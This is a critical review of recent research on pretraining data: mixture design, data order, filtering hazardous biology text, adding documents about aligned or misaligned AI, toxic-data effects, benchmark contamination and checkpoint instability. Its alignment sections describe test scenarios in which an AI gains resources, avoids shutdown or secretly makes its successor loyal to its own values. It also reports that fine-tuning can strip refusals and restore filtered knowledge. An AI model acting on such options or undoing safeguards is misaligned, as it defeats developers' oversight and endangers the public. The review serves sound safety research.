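To estimate θ, Tang and colleagues predict each run's score and log-shares from the pool alone, then regress the errors in the predicted scores on the errors in the predicted log-shares. Suppose a run scores 2 points higher than predicted when its log-share of code is 0.5 higher than predicted, and the other domains have no effect. The coefficient for code is then 2 / 0.5 = 4. One version of the method sets the shares in proportion to the positive coefficients and gives the other domains no share, so coefficients of 3, 1 and −2 would give shares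 of 75%, 25% and 0%.

Within the 512 runs, the estimate can reasonably be interpreted as causal because the researchers drew the mixtures at random, without regard to the pool or earlier results. The paper credits its statistical method with removing confounding, but the random draws had already prevented confounding by the pool. The adjustment can still reduce noise and let the effects differ between pools.

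Some of the researchers' conclusions go beyond what they randomised. They did not vary writing style and difficulty separately, so their finding that mathematics and code help poorly written pools less is a correlation. The coefficients for single domains are also hard to interpret, because the shares must add up to 1. No run could raise the share of code without lowering the share of at least one of the other four domains, so any estimate of code's separate effect depends partly on the formula the researchers assumed. Petty and colleagues used two designs because of this same problem.

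Applying the estimate to a new setting also assumes that the 512 runs include pools and mixtures like those in that setting (overlap), and that a mixture chosen for a small model suits a larger one. Tang and colleagues tested the second assumption by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 examples. The better of their two mixtures averaged 62.3 on the benchmarks they had used to define the outcome, compared with 60.0 for equal shares of the five domains. On other benchmarks, it averaged 48.0, compared with 49.6 for equal shares.

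Accounting for the pool may not have added much. The mixture from a simpler regression that ignored the pool scored 61.3 with the 7-billion-parameter model. With the small model, it scored 33.3, while the two versions of the new method scored 32.8 and 33.9. The best result came from a different dataset of long worked solutions in code and mathematics, where the new method's mixture scored 66.7 and equal shares scored 63.8. The comparisons appear to rest on single runs, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

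### Which source comes first

The experiments described so far used data mixtures with fixed proportions. Many developers instead train in stages, with general web text early and more code or mathematics later. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) asked whether the early text makes it harder for a model to learn what comes later.

In one experiment, researchers trained language models with about 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. In the first half of training, a model received either English or one of four alternatives: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, models in both conditions received three English batches for every batch of the alternative. At all three sizes, models that started with an alternative ended with a substantially higher loss on English than models that started with English.

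Harwani and Zheng attribute this to primacy bias, in which early data leave a model less able to fit later data. But their two conditions also differ in the amount of English training. At the largest model size, each half of training lasted 43,000 steps, and the English-first model trained on English for 75,250 steps in total, compared with 32,250 for the other model. One would expect the second model to be worse at English whatever the order. They observed that each half was largely long enough for the models to converge, which would make the extra English less important. Still, a fairer test would give both models the same batches in a different order.

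The claim in the title, that this kind of training favours large models, depends mainly on experiments with much smaller networks that classify images. Harwani and Zheng first trained these networks on images with random labels and then mostly on correctly labelled ones. Small networks stayed less accurate than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels. The gap shrank as the networks got wider and almost disappeared in the widest. However, random labels teach a network nothing useful, whereas German and code share a good deal with English.

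The language-model results cannot show whether size itself reduces the harm, because Harwani and Zheng increased the amount of training along with the number of parameters so that every model would have too little capacity for its data. The harm persisted at 1 billion parameters, but a model of that size trained on the smaller model's data might have shown less of it.

They also tried replacing 30% of all batches, in both halves of training, with English from the later corpus. This lowered the final loss on English in the 1-billion-parameter models. It also lowered the combined loss on English and the alternative, so the improvement on English outweighed any worsening on the alternative.

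The improvement may come from early exposure to English, as Harwani and Zheng believe, but the change also made the overall mixture more even. Under their settings, the largest model would go from about 32,000 English steps and 54,000 other steps to about 48,000 and 38,000. Training a model on the second mixture, but still holding English back until the second half, would show how much of the improvement comes from the order.

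## Adding or filtering content to change values and hazardous knowledge

The experiments on code, filters and data order mostly measured models' loss or test scores. Developers also care about which dangerous facts a model knows and whether it would deceive its users. Researchers have recently tried to change both by removing text from the pretraining corpus or adding text that describes the behaviour they want.

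Most people use a model only after post-training, when developers train it to hold conversations, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A change to the pretraining data matters to these users only if its effect survives post-training.

### Removing text on biological threats

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo a model's training to refuse dangerous questions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is harder to add knowledge that the model never acquired.

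They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, and this removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. For the last 50 billion tokens, they also tried passing the flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them, so the strict filter probably removed a lot of harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that this problem is common because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

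The test consisted of multiple-choice questions on biology that stands in for hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public version, compared with 25% for guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a topic. Filtering caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

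The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the filtered subject. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

That is strong evidence that the gap lasts longer than a refusal, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the original training tokens. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could run a few thousand more steps at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be obtaining suitable text.

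The filtered models could still use information in the prompt, and did well on a separate set of 1,000 questions when given a passage containing the answer. Cohen and colleagues' models, trained on anonymised text, similarly lost facts but could still find them in a passage. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

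O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the subject. They found no convincing benefit beyond filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Adding text has worked better than removing it for changing how models behave. Web corpora contain science fiction about murderous computers and technical papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model told it is an AI will act as these texts describe.

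Their test has 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario in which an AI has two options. The misaligned option would help the AI pursue almost any goal of its own, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. For each of 2,671 questions, the researchers used language models to write thousands of documents, including news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries, in which an AI in a similar situation chooses one option or the other. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

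The models again had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the data when the researchers added them throughout training. In other versions, the researchers added about 500 million tokens of these documents only during midtraining (the last 9% of training, which uses more carefully selected text) or in a short extra stage at the end. They also trained a model on data from which a keyword filter had removed most text about AI (9.3% of the pretraining data).

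The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before and after post-training. Guessing would give 50%.

| Change to the corpus | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 → 35 | 40 → 29 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31 → 31 | 22 → 25 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9 → 13 | 6 → 10 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 6 → 24 | 4 → 22 |
| Aligned documents at the end | 1 → 15 | 1 → 13 |
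| Misaligned documents throughout | 51 → 27 | 40 → 19 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining | 67 → 45 | 60 → 38 |
| Misaligned documents at the end | 74 → 46 | 68 → 39 |

Before post-training, adding aligned documents reduced misaligned answers far more than filtering did, and doing both helped only slightly more. The effect carried over to the held-out questions. The gap between the unchanged model and the one given aligned documents throughout was 36 points before post-training and 22 points after. A gap remained after the researchers fine-tuned the models on another 728 million tokens of quiz questions and Python code.

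The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from these numbers. The unchanged model's 45% is close to guessing. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%, and the unchanged model had the strongest bias of this kind. Some of its misaligned answers may therefore reflect confusion about the task. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which trained on much more data, gave misaligned answers 15% of the time after its own post-training, so a model can reach a similar level without this method.

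The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45% when the aligned documents were present throughout, and scores on two of the tests fell by 11 points. Adding the documents later lowered the average by about 2 points.

Other researchers have objected that the effect may depend on how closely the documents resemble the test. The held-out questions have no matching documents, but they are still two-option dilemmas about AI, written by the same language model. Tice and colleagues accept that this resemblance may be the main reason for their results. When they instead added fiction about kind and loyal AI companions, misaligned answers fell much less. They suggest this could also be because stories spend many words on plot and scenery.

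Filtering out text about how AI systems cheat on their training tasks may also leave a model less able to recognise or correct such behaviour in itself. A more basic doubt about the whole approach is that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might work out that it should seek power even if its training data never described an AI doing so. These models are too small to test that.

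### Why an effect can reverse after post-training

Adding misaligned documents throughout pretraining raised the share of misaligned answers from 45% to 51% before post-training. After post-training, the model trained with these documents gave misaligned answers 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained without them. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reversal with toxic language.

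They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data, with two training runs per mixture. The table compares the models trained with 0% and 10% toxic data after several treatments. The scores measure the toxicity of the models' output on the Toxigen test, from 0 to 100.

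| Treatment | Clean corpus | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Preference training shows the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. Steering pushes the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as the model writes.

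The reversal is possible because post-training does not lower every model's score by the same amount. If b is the score before post-training and r is the reduction it brings, the effect of changing the corpus on the final score is

final effect = (b₁ − b₀) − (r₁ − r₀)

where 1 marks the changed corpus and 0 the original. For preference training, the toxic text raised the initial score by 8.1 points. But the reduction was 22.0 points for the model with toxic text and 2.5 for the clean one, a difference of 19.5. The final effect was therefore 8.1 − 19.5 = −11.4.

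Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. They measure how far a feature i overlaps with others by

entanglement(i) = max |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

where v_i is the direction that represents the feature, scaled to length 1. In a tiny artificial model with more features than dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. In the language models, simple classifiers could identify toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal activations after training on 4chan. This fits the explanation, but they did not measure entanglement in the language models, or change it to see whether detoxification became easier.

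Stronger steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the steering results also need to be compared at settings that worsen prediction equally. Medium steering of the model pretrained with toxic text and strong steering of the clean model worsened prediction by about the same amount. At those settings, the model pretrained with toxic text had a toxicity score of 8.2 on Toxigen, compared with 19.8 for the clean model, but it had no advantage on a second test (14.3 compared with 13.3). Preference training provides better evidence, because it gave the model pretrained with toxic text a large advantage on both tests with little extra harm to prediction.

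The benefit from steering peaked at 10% toxic text and then declined as more was added. Timing may also matter, because misaligned documents that Tice and colleagues added late in training still raised the rate of misaligned answers after post-training. A developer therefore cannot tell from the base model alone whether the final effect will be good or bad. The trade-off that Longpre and colleagues found for toxicity filters could also change after post-training.

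### Tests on other models in 2026

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. OpenAI trained one version on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then received post-training for mathematics, code and reasoning, but no safety training.

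On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller. On most tests of realistic conversation, the versions trained with aligned and misaligned documents performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the version with no added documents. On agentic tasks, the average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, however the AI in the text behaves. These results support the objection about resemblance, though OpenAI added the documents only late in training and used just one kind.

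The effect of added content may depend on when in training it is introduced. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short comments to about 10% of the documents in a corpus, written in the voice of the future assistant to assess each document against a written set of values. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model on the comments throughout and another on the same comments only at the end. Only the model trained on them throughout made fewer risky choices on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Adding the comments at the end was still enough to make the model more resistant to prompts designed to get around its refusals.

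This seems to conflict with the success of late documents in *Alignment Pretraining*, but those documents were much closer to the test. Minder and colleagues also found that early comments helped less when the post-training answers did not express the same values in a similar way. On the dilemmas, the gap between early and late comments grew from about 4 points with a smaller model and corpus to 19 with the larger ones, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

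*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that identical fine-tuning can produce different values depending on the documents a model trained on earlier. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested how robust this effect is in models with up to 110 billion parameters. The models had to choose ships for invented trade routes. Some first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

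When the fine-tuning examples fitted both motives, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had been trained on the profit documents. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive, these rates fell to 13% and 46% respectively. In conversation, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

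Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of fine-tuning. Training on the charter documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them. This transfer was real but limited, like that of CLIP models that could recognise some drawings despite being trained without any.

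### Facts and dispositions

Facts seem easier to filter out of pretraining data than dispositions. A precise fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model trained without them has little else to learn it from. Politeness, deceit and obedience appear throughout ordinary text, so a model can still learn them after the worst examples are removed. O'Brien and colleagues propose this distinction to explain why filtering worked for biology, while earlier attempts to filter toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

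A disposition that carries over to new topics can still be easy to overwrite, and the change can spread to new topics too. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, all the models started giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, including those pretrained with added aligned documents.

The distinction is still a hypothesis, because the studies of facts and dispositions used different corpora, tests and kinds of later training. Gaps in knowledge may also be less secure for subjects that a model can piece together from related text, as models did with grammatical constructions missing from their training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) includes among its unresolved questions whether dangerous abilities can emerge this way from harmless documents that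 pass a filter.

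## Hidden test overlap, unstable checkpoints and closed corpora

Developers usually search their training data for copies of test questions and delete them, but most of these searches compare strings of characters or words. They miss reworded questions and programs that do the same job with different code. When these stay in the training data, a good test score may be weak evidence of how well the model handles anything new.

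### The same task in different words

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, even if the two are written differently. Soft contamination is training on such duplicates. For example, one question in MBPP, a test of simple Python programming, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data contain a function that does this with a different method and different variable names.

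The researchers searched a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data for the texts closest in meaning, rather than wording, to each test item. Such texts often share a topic without being duplicates, so a language model checked up to 100 of the closest matches per test item from each of five datasets for duplicates. A stronger model rechecked the pairs the first model accepted.

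Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a harder test of competitive programming. The search found none for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. The best standard method of removing test items caught only 6.5% of the semantic duplicate pairs for CodeForces and 0.27% of those for MBPP.

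Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because they searched so little of the pretraining data and their judge missed some real duplicates. That interpretation is safer for MBPP than for CodeForces. In a check against 190 hand-labelled items, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. Even a 1% error rate would produce at least one false duplicate for 63% of problems if the judge checked 100 unrelated pairs for each and its errors were independent. The second judge presumably removed many of these errors. They hardly matter for MBPP, because the closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of problems. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, and the rest of the 75.9% depends on matches further down the list.

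### Training on duplicates

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each test, then tested it on both halves. For MuSR, they made semantic duplicates by writing a new story around the same chain of clues. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, and for MBPP, they rewrote the programs. They also gave the model a control test meant to require similar skills. The table gives accuracy (%).

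| Test | Fine-tuning data | Half with duplicates | Other half | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | New stories, same clues | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded puzzles | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
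| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Rewritten programs | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Training on a duplicate of one MuSR mystery helped the model with that mystery no more than with the others, so it had evidently learned how to solve this kind of mystery. Training on texts that were only close to MuSR in topic made little difference. As with the domain contamination of CLIP's tests, deleting duplicates of individual test items wouldn't solve the problem if similar items stayed in the training data.

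Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain reaches new items from the same test but not related tests. The evidence that it doesn't reach related tests is much weaker than the evidence that it reaches new items. Olmo 3 scored 28% on MuSR's control, where guessing would give about 24%, so the control was probably too hard to show an improvement. ZebraLogic's control consists of science questions, and the reworded puzzles produced no clear gain that could have carried over. On MBPP, the control score rose by almost 12 points, which counts against the claim. The researchers themselves describe the flat control scores as only weak evidence against transfer.

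They also tried a smaller dose of duplicates, based on their estimate from the MBPP results that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 mysteries was 10 to 11 points higher than without the duplicates, in Olmo 3 and in two Qwen models. Part of this gap for Olmo 3 arose because accuracy without the duplicates fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten.

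The paper describes this dose as natural, but the rate comes from elementary programming tasks, which are common on the web, and the same search had found no duplicates of MuSR. In total, murder mysteries made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. The experiment is good evidence that a fairly small amount of similar material can raise scores on unseen items. It can't show how much of any published score is due to such material, and the effect could be different in pretraining, where each item is a much smaller share of the data.

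### Generalisation that comes and goes

Even when a test doesn't overlap with the training data, the result can depend on when researchers stop training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested saved checkpoints of the open models Olmo 3 and Apertus on questions where a tempting pattern leads to the wrong answer.

One of Wen and colleagues' prompts contains 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next problem breaks the sequence. If it is 68 − 62, for example, the correct answer is 6, but a model that continues the sequence answers 33. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 got 81% of these problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The researchers call such swings mode-hopping.

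They found similar swings on different tests. In one, the prompt listed 90 facts about Hitler without naming him. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the larger Olmo 3 identified him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions that needed a further step, such as naming his doctor, moved between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. Over the same period, its accuracy on ten ordinary datasets was stable.

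The arithmetic test compares the probabilities of two answers, so the model scores 0% if it gives 33 a higher probability than 6 on every item. A model with that score may still be able to subtract, and it might have got the same problem right without the misleading sequence before it.

Results on ordinary datasets were stable, so general noise in the testing is an unlikely explanation. Right-or-wrong scoring can turn a smooth change into a sudden jump, but the difference in probability between the two answers swung as well. Wen and colleagues also considered whether the parameters were bouncing around, as they can when each update is large. One extra training step hardly changed the answers, even at a high learning rate, and averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. This evidence rules out jitter from one step to the next, but it is weaker against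 slower drift, since many steps separate two checkpoints that are 20 billion tokens apart.

Wen and colleagues suggest that a model has limited capacity, that general methods compete for it with shallow patterns learned early in training, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which prevails. In a small experiment, they selected pretraining data that had made the model better or worse at the arithmetic test during the original run, then continued training a checkpoint on one kind or the other. Accuracy settled higher or lower, as intended, whereas it kept swinging when the data was chosen at random.

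Data selection can therefore steer this behaviour, at least on the test used to select the data. It is less certain that data caused the original swings. The developers had shuffled the corpus, so two neighbouring stretches of 20 billion tokens have almost the same composition. If data did cause the swings, the differences responsible must have been finer than that. The good and bad checkpoints also varied from test to test, so data that steadies a model on one test may not steady it on another. The researchers call the experiment preliminary.

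### Mistaking a swing for a data effect

Suppose a team trains one model on an original corpus and another on an edited one, and gives both the arithmetic test after the same number of tokens. The edit doesn't change how often a model is misled by the sequence, but the two models' scores rise and fall at different times. If the first model scores 81% and the second 0%, the team will wrongly report that the edit destroyed the model's ability to generalise.

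Comparisons between single checkpoints could often show a large difference between equally good corpora. If each model scored 0% at a random third of its checkpoints and 81% at the rest, two models trained on equally good corpora would differ by 81 points in 44% of such comparisons (2 × 1/3 × 2/3). Averaging over 12 checkpoints per model would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 16 points, if the checkpoints were independent. The team could then detect a very large effect of the edit, but not a loss of 10 points. They would also need several training runs per corpus, because scores also vary between identical runs.

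Most of the retraining experiments on facts measured something closer to the ordinary datasets, which were stable, so their results are probably more reliable. Experiments on values seem more vulnerable to instability. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints on insecure code, some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. Tice and colleagues did only one run per corpus.

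The differences can also persist after post-training. Wen and colleagues took one checkpoint that did well on their tests (at 4.5 trillion tokens) and one that did badly (at 4.9 trillion), and gave both the same further training in mathematics. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one 29.8%. Because they chose these two for their contrast, the gap between two ordinary checkpoints would usually be smaller. Still, 6.5 points is more than Kim and colleagues gained by selecting documents whose vocabulary matched their tests.

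### The strongest models

Wen and colleagues could do this work because the developers of Olmo 3 and Apertus publish their data and checkpoints. The companies with the strongest models don't publish theirs, and those models have done things that would have seemed out of reach a year ago.

A clear case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that frontier models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The newer scores in the table are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which takes them from results the foundation released on 4 December.

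| Model | Standard setup (%) | Setup adapted to the developer's models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

In the standard setup, a model carries only its selected notes from one move to the next. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

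Models of this kind passed the March scores within six months, so those scores were not a fixed limit. Similarly, experiments on CLIP, BERT and DALL·E 3 show that gaps in the training data harmed those models at that size and with those training methods, but not that the harm stays the same as everything else improves. A low score may also understate what the same model can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves and condensing long conversations tripled its score. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from 30% to 100% by placing it in a different agent system.

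These results don't show how much of the progress came from the composition of the pretraining corpus, though. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, and all of those scores come from one model with the same training history. Between March and December, developers changed both their models and the software around them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Isolating the effect of the corpus would require a version of Astra with a different corpus and identical post-training, which only OpenAI could train. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the model impressive but points out that outsiders don't know how it works or how robust its abilities are.

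It is also unclear how new the games were to the models. The table's scores for GPT-6 Astra come from non-public games, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the organisers reported top scores on earlier versions only for non-public tasks, to reduce overfitting and contamination. Keeping games private protects against training on copies of the test items but, as the MuSR experiment shows, does less against training on similar ones. A developer could train on the public games or generate thousands of others like them, and outsiders cannot check whether any did.

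Solving some puzzles of this sort may not require a huge web corpus. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the previous version, ARC-AGI-2.

### Is it enough to train on more tasks?

It arguably doesn't matter whether a model generalises to a task or has been trained on millions of examples of it. If a model does badly on some kind of task, developers can add that kind of task to its training, and a user who wants help with a spreadsheet won't care how the model learned to give it. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this as a fundamental objection to their own project and accept that it is valid.

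The evidence in its favour is fairly strong. Training on mysteries helped Olmo 3 with new mysteries, and training on drawings helped CLIP with new drawings. Practice on a kind of task can also take a model well beyond the examples. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has proved the Riemann hypothesis, and no training document could have contained a semantic duplicate of a proof that nobody had found. But developers train their models heavily on mathematics, which has an unlimited supply of problems and reliable ways to check many of the answers. The proof is therefore evidence that good coverage of a field can lead to new results in it, and weaker evidence about fields with poor coverage.

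Spiesberger and colleagues answer that developers who do this should at least say so, since people reading a test score normally assume that the test is separate from the training data. They add that even very good interpolation between training examples may not be the same as handling unfamiliar inputs.

Developers can add a task to the training data only if they know about it. This is easy for common office work, and developers can learn from users' requests what they have missed. It is much harder for rare emergencies, or for choices that an AI system faces only once it has more power or autonomy than it had in training. A high score on the tasks that developers thought of is weak evidence about those cases, and because companies keep their data secret, it is hard for outsiders to tell which cases the data leaves out.
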